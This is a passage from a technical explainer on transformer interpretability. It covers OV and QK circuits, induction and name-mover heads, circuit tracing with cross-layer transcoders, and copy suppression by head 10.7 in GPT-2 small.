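The attention score in the second step comes from another vocabulary-by-vocabulary table, W_E^T W^h2_QK W^h1_OV W_E. Its rows are current tokens and its columns are the tokens just before the source. For induction, the score should be high when the two tokens match. Elhage and colleagues applied their eigenvalue measure of copying to this table and to the OV table, and every induction head scored near the maximum on both. They had chosen these heads for their strong K-composition, but strong K-composition does not guarantee positive eigenvalues, so the result supports the explanation.

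An induction head's OV table shows only that it copies. A head that repeats earlier words indiscriminately could have the same table, because only the QK side determines when the copying happens. The previous-token head's table is even less helpful, because it lists how the preceding token directly changes the next token's logits, while the head's main function is to supply keys for the induction head. In the matching table, its OV matrix is multiplied by W_QK instead of the unembedding. Removing the head would disable induction even if all the logit changes in its own table were small.

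*Talking Heads* (2024) describes a similar arrangement in GPT-2 small, where inhibition heads influence the queries of "mover" heads, which copy tokens to the output. The inhibition heads stop the movers from attending to certain tokens, and so affect the prediction by controlling what the movers copy.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests the standard explanation on another two-layer attention-only model, with eight heads per layer. The researchers chose texts ending in tokens after which induction tends to help. They then replaced the induction heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated texts, which increased the loss (the average negative log probability of the correct token) from 0.160 to 0.213. Next, they restored only the inputs that the standard explanation says matter, and measured how much of this 0.053 gap the model recovered:

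| Input to the induction heads | Restricted to | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Values | the source token's embedding | 90% |
| Keys | the previous token, through the previous-token head | 79% |
| Queries | the current token's embedding | 51% |
| All three | the same restrictions together | 35% |

The first row shows the effect of the OV table's assumption that the head reads a plain embedding, which lost 10% of the gap. The loss fell to 3% when the values also included what first-layer heads write by attending to the source token from its own position, with attention weights taken from an unrelated text. So most of what the table missed was a fairly predictable change to the embedding.

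The keys and queries needed larger corrections, so the simple account of when these induction heads copy was much less accurate than the simple account of what they copy. The heads used the last three tokens rather than one, and their queries relied on first-layer heads that attend to other copies of the current token. With these additions, the explanation recovered 86% of the gap.

### How much virtual heads contribute

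One virtual head may matter little, but 144 of them could matter together. A researcher cannot simply switch them off, because a virtual head is not a separate component of the running model. Elhage and colleagues get around this with a procedure that limits how many heads a path can pass through:

1. Run the model normally and save all the attention patterns.
2. Run it again, forcing every head to use its saved pattern. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. Only the direct path now reaches the logits. Record the loss.
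3. Run it again with the same patterns, adding the outputs saved in step 2 and saving the new ones that the heads compute. The step 2 outputs came from embeddings alone, so the logits now contain the direct path and the single-head terms. Record the loss.
4. Run it once more, adding the outputs saved in step 3. In that step the second-layer heads were reading a stream that included first-layer outputs, so the virtual-head terms now reach the logits too. For a two-layer model, this restores the full prediction.

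The fall in loss between steps 2 and 3 measures the contribution of single heads, and the further fall in step 4 measures that of virtual heads. In this model, the virtual heads reduced the loss only slightly. When the researchers split the single-head terms by layer, they concluded that the second-layer heads deserved the most attention.

The first layer still matters, because the second-layer heads could not find the right token without it. Every run uses attention patterns from the intact model, and the previous-token head helped to form those patterns. The procedure therefore attributes the benefit of induction to the second-layer heads.

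Elhage and colleagues had also looked for composition in the weights. For V-composition, they divided the Frobenius norm of W^h2_OV W^h1_OV by the product of the two matrices' norms, then subtracted the value expected for random matrices. Their original diagram, which was affected by the norm error in their software, showed significant K-composition with a single first-layer head and no other composition. For K-composition, the faulty calculation measured how much a later head's query draws on the same directions the earlier head writes to. This measure is high for induction and filters out most other composition. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The previous-token head remained just as important. The term-importance result still holds because it compares losses and does not use these norms.

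Virtual heads matter more in some other small models. Adhikari trained a two-layer version of the eight-token name model, with one head per layer, and subtracted the first head's output from the second head's query, key and value inputs in turn. Accuracy fell by about 100% for the queries, 93% for the values and 27% for the keys. This is a harsh test, since the second head never received such inputs in training, but the drop for values is hard to explain if V-composition plays a negligible role.

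V-composition can also hurt performance. *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, a 2024 study of two-layer models, ablated first-layer heads one at a time while holding the second layer's attention patterns fixed, so that only the values could change. One head mattered mainly through V-composition. Removing any of three others improved performance, although the same three were important for forming the attention patterns. Their output helps later heads find the right token, but it also enters the values and seems to interfere with what those heads copy.

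### From a head to a neuron

MLP layers add another kind of indirect path. Each number that an MLP layer passes through its non-linear activation function belongs to one neuron. If W_I is the layer's first matrix, with one row per neuron, then

W_I W_OV W_E

gives the exact change in each neuron's input when the head attends to each token with full weight. It is the OV table with neurons in place of output tokens, and in a one-layer model it is exact for the same reasons, again leaving normalisation aside. On the other side of the neuron, W_U times the layer's output weights gives the change in each logit per unit of neuron output.

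The activation function in between is the difficulty. Many models use GeLU, which multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. Suppose that attending to some token raises a neuron's input by 1, and that each unit of the neuron's output adds 3 to the logit of "mind":

| Neuron's input | Neuron's output | Change in output | Change in logit of "mind" |
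|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | −0.05 to −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.34 |
| −1 to 0 | −0.16 to 0 | +0.16 | +0.48 |
| 2 to 3 | 1.95 to 3.00 | +1.04 | +3.12 |

The effect of the same push from the head is more than six times as large starting from 2 as from −1, and it has the opposite sign starting from −2. The starting point depends on the current token, the other tokens that the head attends to and every other head in the layer, so no single number for the pair "keep" and "mind" can describe the effect.

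This dependence also lets a neuron avoid the "keep in bay" mistake that a single head has to make. Suppose the activation function is a simpler one that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, and the neuron's input starts at −1. If attending to "keep" adds 1 and the current token "in" adds 1, the neuron has a nonzero output only when both are present, so it can raise the logit of "mind" in just that case.

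One way to keep a single table is to average over contexts. The Jacobian lens does this for whole layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* computes the average over 1,000 prompts and includes effects on later positions. Applying the resulting matrix before the unembedding would add typical indirect effects to an OV table. But an average over the three rows above would be wrong for each of them, so such a table shows a head's typical effect and can miss its effect on a given prompt.

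Even with exact inputs, an analyst has to work out what the neurons represent. Elhage and colleagues had little success with this, except for neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. Most neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things.

### Tracing effects between learned features

Circuit tracing, a method from the AI company Anthropic, replaces neurons with features that are easier to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a "cross-layer transcoder" to imitate a model's MLP layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training keeps all but around a hundred features inactive at each token. The researchers trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model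 and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

The imitation is imperfect. On prompts that the 18-layer model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the largest transcoder led to the same top prediction half the time. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms that make up the difference at each layer and position. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their observed values. The input to each feature is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms.

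When one feature affects another through a single head, its contribution is

source activation × attention weight × (target's reading vector · W_OV × source's writing vector)

This is an entry of an OV table with features in place of tokens, scaled by how active the source is. The full contribution also adds up paths that skip the heads and paths through several heads in a row (virtual heads). The researchers draw the contributions as a graph and remove the weaker parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing 20% of the behaviour explained.

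In one example, a model reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". Features for the word "Digital" feed features at the last position that promote an acronym with D in the right place, and those feed features that promote "DAG". The heads' OV circuits carry the information to the last position, and the MLP layers amplify it. The word features also affect the "DAG" logit through simpler, apparently weaker paths that pass through heads but no MLP layer. An OV table covers only the paths of this second kind that pass through a single head.

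The graph's arithmetic is exact on the original prompt, but the graph may still misdescribe the mechanism. To check, Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both the real model and its replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

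In newer transcoders, less influence passes through error terms. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between layers. With the same total of 360 active features per token, the share of influence that runs from input tokens to the prediction without passing through an error term was 0.04 higher than when the number was fixed in each layer. But transcoders replace only MLP layers, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that direct effects computed this way are exact, though they omit any influence features have on attention patterns.

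### Why the head attended there

The omission is clear in an example of induction. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the graph, features on the earlier "Sally" lead to the logit of "Sally", but nothing links that choice to the word "Aunt" before it. Ameisen and colleagues call this a kind of regression, since the analysis of two-layer models had already explained induction.

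Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) add the missing analysis of attention scores in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so if each residual stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum of terms, one for each pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each link in the graph. The number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers a link spans, so they use features from every layer's residual stream and let each link cross only one layer. The drawback is that effects through MLP layers are no longer linear.

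In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. Earlier heads carry "Aunt" forward to "Sally", as a previous-token head would, but they do this by matching first names with the titles that precede them.

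The model's answer can depend on which heads attend to a word. Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. Both answers depended on features at the word "banana", but different heads attended to that word in each case. Differences in the features themselves did not explain why one answer was yes and the other no. One group of heads attends when the colour matches the object, and another when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no.

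Many heads may carry a single link, which can make the detail overwhelming. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) addresses this by training GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. Accounting for 90% of the effect between features then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in the original model.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) applies the same kind of analysis to individual heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. One head attends from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream", and raises the logit of a line break. It matches sounds rather than tokens, but its OV circuit copies as in ordinary induction, so the researchers attribute the inexact matching entirely to QK. Another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a" because an earlier head had written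 features about Zambia at the position of "a", which can't be seen from the tokens alone. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

These methods explain attention scores, but not how the scores compete in the softmax. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position but have no automatic way to find the comparisons that matter. Luger and colleagues studied one pair of positions at a time, and note that they would miss a head that attends to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind otherwise. The two-head model that reads pairs of numbers works this way.

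*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) accounts for the competition when tracing why a head attended where it did. The researchers applied their method to many versions of the two-name task in three language models, tracing each correctly answered prompt separately. They found no single circuit for the task. The heads and connections involved changed systematically with sentence structure, so even a complete explanation of one prompt may not apply to a rephrased one.

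## Name-mover heads in GPT-2 small: testing whether a head copies

OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) has 12 layers, each with 12 heads followed by an MLP. For most heads in this model, neither assumption behind the end-to-end OV circuit strictly holds. Wang and colleagues still used a version of the table to test what a few late heads do when the model predicts which of two names comes next.

In the indirect object identification task, a typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". The correct answer is the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates and 100 first names, with the correct name coming first in some prompts and second in others. The model's mean logit difference was 3.56, and it preferred the correct name to the other one 99.3% of the time. It gave the correct name an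 average probability of only 49%, because words such as "the" and "them" are also plausible continuations. These words don't affect the logit difference, which compares only the two names.

### Finding the heads that write the name

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They used path patching to replace one head's output at a time with that head's output on a similar sentence about three unrelated people, and measured how the logit difference changed.

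Only a few of the 144 heads had a large effect. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero, so it is in the tenth layer. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so they normally favour the correct name. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so those two normally work against the correct name.

The three positive heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, and called them name movers. If the heads do copy, a head's output in the direction of a name's unembedding vector should grow with its attention to that name. The correlation between the two was above 0.81 over 500 samples.

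A correlation like this doesn't prove that the head reads the name itself. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial that repeats parts of the study on eight prompts, warns that a head may attend to a position for information that earlier layers wrote there. For example, the full stop at the end of a sentence may hold a summary of the sentence. An earlier layer might likewise have marked "Mary" as the answer, and the head might be moving that mark.

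Another experiment made the heads copy the wrong name. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-inhibition heads, attend to the second "John" and change the name movers' queries so that they avoid John. They pass on two signals, one about where the repeated name first occurred and one about which name it was. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these four heads with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals pointed to the other name:

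| Signals pointing to the other name | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|
| neither | 3.55 |
| name only | 1.77 |
| position only | −0.99 |
| both | −3.16 |

With both signals reversed, the name movers attended to "John" and copied it, and the model favored "John" about as strongly as it had favored "Mary". So the QK side selects the name, and the OV side copies whichever name the head attends to.

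### The copy score

To check that the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues tested their OV matrices with a procedure they call the copy score:

1. Run the model and take the residual stream at a name's position, just after the first MLP layer.
2. Multiply this vector by the head's OV matrix. The result is what the head would write if it gave the name its full attention and the name's position still held this early vector.
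3. Apply the final normalisation and the unembedding to get a logit for every token.
4. Check whether the name is among the five tokens with the highest logits.

The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples that pass. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. A head is unlikely to pass by accident, because the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Even a head that always raised the same five names would pass only about 5% of the time if all 100 names were equally common. A high score therefore requires the head to write something different for each name.

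For heads 10.7 and 11.10, Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV matrix, so that the top five tokens are those whose logits the head lowers the most. These heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. They attend to names, as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to, so the researchers call them negative name movers. The researchers speculate that such heads limit the loss when the model would otherwise be confidently wrong. Head 10.7 also lowers the logits of tokens it attends to in general text.

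In terms of the OV table, the copy score depends on whether the diagonal entry in each name's column is among the largest in that column. It doesn't measure how large that entry is. Step 3 divides the head's output by its own size, so a head that wrote the same vectors at a tenth of the strength would get the same score.

A head can also score high without taking part in the task. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classifies heads from their weights alone. It labels all three name movers as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing them, but it also finds 21 other name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, only six of which Wang and colleagues had identified. To tell which of the heads that can copy names do so on these prompts, we need path patching and attention patterns.

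*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) adapts the score to test whether a head continues a sequence, replacing the name in step 4 with the number that follows the input number. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses the original score to check whether name movers copy names at different stages of training.

### Why the first MLP layer replaces the embedding

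The copy score starts from the vector after the first MLP layer because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, so each token has a single vector for both. The direct path from a token to the logits, W_U W_E, is then a symmetric table of dot products between these vectors. If "Barack" raises the logit of "Obama", then "Obama" raises the logit of "Barack" by the same amount. The table's diagonal also tends to be large, which favours repeating the current token. The first MLP layer can turn the shared vector into one that is more useful to later layers.

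In an appendix, *Copy Suppression* tests whether later layers depend on the raw embedding by subtracting it from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer adds its output. Over 3,000 documents, the loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, when it should have risen if later layers depended on the raw embedding. By that point, the rest of the stream already held the information about the token that later layers needed.

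*Copy Suppression* therefore defines a token's effective embedding as the output of the first MLP layer when attention is switched off, so that nothing from other tokens can enter. Writing MLP0 for that layer, the table becomes

W_U W_OV MLP0(W_E)

The MLP layer is non-linear, so a researcher has to pass each token through it rather than multiply three matrices. The copy score uses a slightly different vector, which comes from a real sentence and so also includes the raw embedding and anything the first layer's heads wrote at the name's position.

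Both versions assume that the intervening layers don't change what the head will copy. Head 9.6 reads the residual stream after eight more layers have added to it, and head 10.0 after nine. For the name movers, the correlation between attention and output supports this assumption because it uses the heads' real outputs on full sentences.

The assumption works less well for attention. *Copy Suppression* examined cases where head 10.7 was most useful and kept only the part of its key input that lay along the effective embedding. The head's attention to the most important tokens, which averaged 0.21, fell by a median of 0.09. The median fall was 0.06 when the paper instead used vectors from a run in which each position could attend only to itself and the start of the text. These token-only vectors include the effect of all the earlier MLP layers on the token, but they still leave out part of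 what determines where the head attends.

### Two meanings of "direct"

When Wang and colleagues say that the name movers affect the logits directly, they are counting paths through later MLP layers as direct. For head 9.9, the measured effect therefore includes the responses of the last three MLP layers, which direct logit attribution (DLA) skips:

| | Path patching to the logits | DLA |
|---|---|---|
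| Later heads | frozen at their original outputs | left out |
| Later MLP layers | recomputed | left out |
| Final normalisation | recomputed | fixed at its original factor |
| Head's output compared with | its output on another sentence | zero |

Suppose that changing a head's output lowers the logit difference by 1.0 through the residual stream alone and by another 0.4 through the MLP layers. Path patching gives an effect of 1.4, while a calculation without the MLP layers gives 1.0. If the MLP layers instead offset 0.4 of the change, path patching gives 0.6. The OV table corresponds to the calculation without the MLP layers.

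On this task, the two methods largely agree. Direct logit attribution (DLA) in TransformerLens showed large positive contributions from heads 9.6 and 9.9 and large negative ones from 10.7 and 11.10. The remaining name mover, 10.0, was one of several heads with weaker effects. Almost all of the logit difference came from the attention heads in layer 9, and the MLP layers contributed very little directly.

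The task also needs the MLP layers. When Wang and colleagues replaced the first MLP layer's output with an average, the model's preference reversed. Replacing any other single layer's output made little difference, but replacing the outputs of all the layers after the first lowered the mean logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. The later MLP layers may compensate for one another, or they may prepare the vectors that the heads read. Wang and colleagues left this question for future work. The copy score can't distinguish between these explanations because it skips every MLP layer after the first.

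### The same heads in GPT-2 medium

Wang and colleagues already had evidence that name movers do more than handle names in one kind of sentence. On sequences of random tokens repeated twice, most of the name movers raised the logit of the token due next, and the negative name movers lowered it.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the same mechanism in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. The model preferred the correct name in all 1,000 of their prompts, and they found name movers, S-inhibition heads and heads that detect repeated names, much as in GPT-2 small. They then gave it a different task, in which a prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 heads that mattered most across the two tasks, 25 were the same, including heads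 15.14 and 16.15, which copy the answer to the output. "Name mover" is therefore too narrow a label for these heads, which could not have been discovered from a copy score computed only on names.

GPT-2 medium also has a negative name mover, head 19.1, but it helps with the name task. The negative heads in GPT-2 small attend to the correct name and lower its logit, while head 19.1 attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. Path patching ranked head 19.1 as the most important head for the logit difference. The OV circuits have the same sign in both models, so whether a negative head helps or hurts depends on which name it attends to.

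Merullo and colleagues tested this on the colour task. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Head 19.1 was nearly inactive, with most of its attention on the first token of the prompt. Forcing this head to split its attention equally between the two wrong colours raised accuracy to 78.1%. Doing the same to three S-inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5%, and doing it to all four heads raised it to 93.7% without introducing any new mistakes.

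The researchers used the right answer to choose the colours, so this is not a practical way to improve the model. But it is good evidence about head 19.1's OV circuit, because they set the attention by hand and the head lowered the logits of the tokens they had chosen. The S-inhibition heads are harder to interpret because they act mainly through the name movers. As expected, the name movers' attention to wrong colours fell, and their contribution to the correct colour roughly tripled.

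The overlap between tasks may not extend to larger models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Large and XL, Merullo and colleagues found no clear overlap between the heads with the largest effects on the two tasks, although both models seemed to use heads that copy.

### How few heads the task needs

The TransformerLens tutorial suggests that a one-layer attention-only model probably could not solve the name task. Attending to each of two "John" tokens with a weight of 0.3 has the same effect as attending to one with a weight of 0.6, so it would be hard to tell at the last position which name occurs twice. Adhikari's two-head model does solve its eight-token version of the task, but it relies on the names always occupying the same three positions. When Adhikari trained it without position vectors, accuracy was only about 70%.

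A copy score would not be very informative for this model, since five tokens are more than half of its vocabulary. Adhikari instead computed the eigenvalues of W_U W_OV W_E for each head. The head dimension is 4, so each matrix has at most four nonzero eigenvalues. The first head's eigenvalues indicate plain copying. For the second head, half are real and positive, and the other half are complex with negative real parts. A complex pair means the matrix partly rotates some combinations of tokens into others, and a negative real part means the result points partly against the original combination. This fits the earlier observation that the second head raises one name's logit and lowers the other's.

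This division of labour differs from the one in GPT-2 small, where the name movers can just copy because earlier heads have already directed their attention. Adhikari suggests that large models may have more complicated circuits than a task requires because they have to learn many tasks at once. The small model makes this plausible, but it has no MLP layers, and its problem, with six names and one template, is much easier than GPT-2's.

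### Errors that the published circuit misses

Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads. Besides the name movers, it includes the heads that influence them, the negative name movers and some backup heads that take over if the name movers are removed. When the outputs of all other heads were replaced by averages, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues knew that the circuit was incomplete. They searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some that left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart.

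"Interpretability in the Wild" also uses the circuit to predict a weakness. If the model finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, then repeating the correct name should cause errors. When Mary was the correct answer, adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, whereas an additional mention of John, the wrong answer, lowered it to 0.4%. The paper notes that these prompts could have been found without the circuit, and that the reason they work is not fully understood.

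A high average score can hide failures on individual prompts. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the circuit chose the same name as GPT-2 small, separately for prompts the model got right and wrong. The model made 884 errors on 100,000 prompts. With the outputs of heads outside the circuit replaced by averages, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of its correct answers but only 15.2% of its errors. Each prompt has only two candidate names, so the circuit answers correctly whenever it fails to reproduce an error. Overall, the circuit is slightly more accurate than the model.

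The circuit reproduced 14.8% of the errors and 94.9% of the correct answers that the model had given by similar margins, so the gap isn't explained by the errors being close calls. The method of ablation made more of a difference. When the researchers replaced the other heads' outputs with those from a single sentence about three people, rather than an average, the circuit reproduced more of the errors (40.6%) but fewer of the correct answers (91.2%).

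Zhang and colleagues then searched for missing parts of the circuit by allowing it to use additional heads at particular positions. They selected 63 additions using separate training and validation prompts. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure reached at most 41.3%. Adding a constant in favour of the repeated name reached only 20.4%, so the extended circuit had captured something about which prompts the model gets wrong.

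With the added heads, the circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors, and Zhang and colleagues traced how. In one of these prompts, Courtney gives someone a bone, and the model answers "Courtney" instead of "Sara". The added heads carry information about the object, here the bone, which changes the signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. When the researchers fed only this changed signal into the queries of the original circuit's name movers, including the negative and backup ones, that circuit gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 prompts. They kept the keys and values fixed, so the name movers still copied as before, but from the wrong position.

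Replacing the information about the object with information about a "snack" restored the correct answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. The researchers don't know which property of the object matters.

The keys also contributed to the errors. Five heads in the first layer change the vector at the correct name, and later MLP layers build on that change. As a result, the name movers retrieve the correct name less and the negative name movers retrieve it more. Supplying only these changed keys to the original circuit reproduced 35 of the errors. An effective embedding computed with attention switched off would omit those five heads' output.

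## Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small: lowering the attended token

On the name task, head 10.7 is a negative name mover. It lowers the correct name's logit, which only makes the model's answer worse. *Copy Suppression* examines what the head does on ordinary text from OpenWebText, a public re-creation of the web pages in GPT-2's training data.

The paper describes a three-step mechanism, which it calls copy suppression. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers copy "love" from the context and predict it as the next token. At "and", head 10.7 detects this prediction and attends back to "love". It then lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct ending, "war", more likely. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, their informal account of the work, that without the head the model ends the phrase with "love".

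The head can raise the probability of "war" without raising its logit. Suppose that without head 10.7, the model would give "love" a probability of 50%, "war" 40% and everything else 10%. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1 and leaves the other logits unchanged, the probabilities become 27%, 58% and 15%.

To see how common this is, the researchers took the 5% of completions where the head reduced the loss the most, which accounted for half of its total benefit. They sampled from these and checked three conditions, one for each step:

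1. Just before head 10.7, the logit lens showed a token from the context among the ten likeliest next tokens.
2. That token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
3. It was also one of the ten whose logits the head lowered the most.

Eighty percent of the sampled completions met all three conditions. In one, a text about easily guessed Adobe passwords reaches the word "Adobe" again, and the head lowers the logit for repeating "Adobe" as the next word, which makes "passwords" more likely. The sample includes only cases where the head is useful, so we can't infer from it what the head does the rest of the time.

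Copy suppression also explains results on narrower tasks. On repeated sequences of random tokens, the negative name movers lower the logit of the token due next, and head 10.7 lowers it more than any other head in GPT-2 small. Head 10.7 also suppresses the correct name the most on the name task. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher) studies prompts whose text contradicts a fact the model has learned. Some heads favour the true answer on these prompts, apparently by suppressing copied tokens in general, since strengthening these heads can also suppress correct facts.

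### The evidence in the weights

To test the OV circuit, *Copy Suppression* uses the table built from effective embeddings. If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, the diagonal entry should be among the lowest in each column. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, it is one of the ten most negative entries in its column. For 98.86%, it is in the bottom 5%, but this is a much easier test because 5% of the vocabulary is about 2,500 tokens. The least suppressed tokens are mostly function words such as "of", "that" and "the".

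The researchers then checked this interpretation on real text. For every pair of positions where the head's attention weight exceeded 10%, they used direct logit attribution (DLA) to find what the head wrote from the source position. In 78.24% of these pairs, the source token was among the ten most suppressed. This is close to the figure from the weights, even though ten layers had added to the head's input vectors. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, since the figure from the weights counts each vocabulary token once, while the figure from real text counts tokens as often as the head attends to them.

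In 42% of the pairs, the source token was in the top ten but another token, usually one related to the source, was suppressed more. For example, attending to "prisons" lowers "prison" the most, and attending to "keley" (from a split "Berkeley") lowers the whole word. Simple rules about plurals, capitals, spaces, word roots and split words covered 90% of these cases. Related words have similar unembedding vectors, which accounts for some of the effect but, the paper concludes, not all of it.

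The QK side needs a table with a different kind of query. A component that predicts "love" writes along the unembedding vector of "love", so the researchers used unembedding vectors as queries and effective embeddings as keys:

W_U W_QK MLP0(W_E)

Each row stands for a predicted token and each column for a token the head might attend to. In 95.72% of rows, the largest entry is on the diagonal, so the head's highest score goes to the token the model is predicting.

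GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that looks for earlier copies of the *current* token might also match unembedding vectors to effective embeddings and produce this result. To test this, the researchers used effective embeddings on the query side too. The diagonal then stood out much less, which suggests that the head does respond to predictions.

An experiment on the name task supports the same conclusion. The researchers replaced the name movers' contribution to head 10.7's input with the name movers' output on sentences about unrelated names. The head then attended almost equally to the two names, with an average difference of 0.08 in attention weight.

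### Keeping only the hypothesised behaviour

These percentages show that the head's weights can do copy suppression, but the head might spend much of its effort on something else. *Copy Suppression* therefore removes everything from the head's output except the hypothesised behaviour and measures how much the model's predictions change. The test restricts the vectors that the head writes from each source position in two ways:

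- The OV restriction keeps only the part of each vector that lies along the source token's unembedding vector, and only if it lowers that token's logit.
- The QK restriction keeps vectors only from the 5% of source tokens that the logit lens ranks as the likeliest next tokens at the destination. It replaces the others with their averages.

At the end of "All's fair in love and", only the part of the vector from "love" that lowers the logit of "love" remains.

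The researchers measure the change in predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π is the model's normal distribution over next tokens and π′ is the distribution after an intervention, then

KL(π, π′) = Σ_i π_i log(π_i / π′_i)

which is zero when the two distributions are the same. Let D_restricted be the average divergence over OpenWebText with the restricted head, and D_ablated the average when mean ablation removes the head's direct effect. The share of the effect that the hypothesis explains is

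1 − D_restricted / D_ablated

| Restriction | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| QK only | 95.2% |
| OV only | 81.1% |
| Both | 76.9% |

Most of the loss comes from the OV restriction. It keeps a single direction for each source token, so it probably discards some of the suppression of related words, such as "prison" when the head attends to "prisons". The two restrictions together preserved more of the effect, 88.1%, in the 1% of completions where ablation changed the predictions most.

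### What the 76.9% covers

The denominator includes only the head's direct effect, so the 76.9% leaves out any effect the head has by changing later components. The researchers chose this denominator after comparing the head's paths to the output and finding that most of its effect on the loss is direct.

Up to half of head 10.7's indirect effect runs through head 11.10, the other negative name mover. Head 11.10 also suppresses predicted tokens, so if head 10.7 has already made "love" less likely, head 11.10 attends to it less. When the researchers ablated all of head 10.7's indirect effects, this information no longer reached head 11.10, which presumably suppressed tokens that head 10.7 had already suppressed. When they left the connection between the two heads intact, the increase in loss was roughly half as large. To their surprise, this made little difference to the KL divergence.

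The score of 76.9% can overstate the share of the logit changes that the restricted head reproduces, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. In the "love" and "war" example, removing the head gives a divergence of 0.111. A restricted head that lowered the logit of "love" by 0.5 instead of 1 would give a divergence of 0.026, so it would score 76% with only half of the effect. Similarly, keeping 30% of every logit change would score about 51%. This makes it less surprising that many other heads in the last three layers also score above 50%, though head 10.7 scores the highest.

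The paper also gives results for the loss, which changes roughly in proportion to the logits. The restricted head preserved 82% of the head's average benefit, an average in which increases and decreases in loss can cancel. When both counted as errors, the figure was 45%. If the restricted head had kept the same fraction of every logit change, a KL score of 76.9% would correspond to a fraction of 52%, so the 45% and 76.9% results are fairly consistent. KL divergence also gives little weight to unlikely tokens, even when one of them is correct and its logit affects the loss. The head worsens almost as many completions as it improves, which is common among late-layer heads.

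The test also does not explain how strongly the head attends to a token, because the restricted head still uses the attention weights from the normal run. In a stricter version, the researchers recomputed each attention score using only the part of the query that lies along the source token's unembedding vector, and left the OV side unchanged. This preserved 25% of the effect, compared with 95.2% for the milder QK restriction. The figure rose to 61% when they included the directions of related words and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. Most of the remaining large errors involved capitalised words, which the head suppresses more than this version predicts.

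So the head attends mainly to predicted tokens, but its query depends on something besides their unembedding vectors, which McDougall and colleagues could not identify. They write that they long believed the unembedding vector was the main input because they had run only experiments that seemed to support this. They found that it was not when they removed the rest of the query.

### Why such heads form

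It seems wasteful for one component to predict a token and a later one to reduce that prediction. *Copy Suppression* offers three possible reasons, which it presents as speculation.

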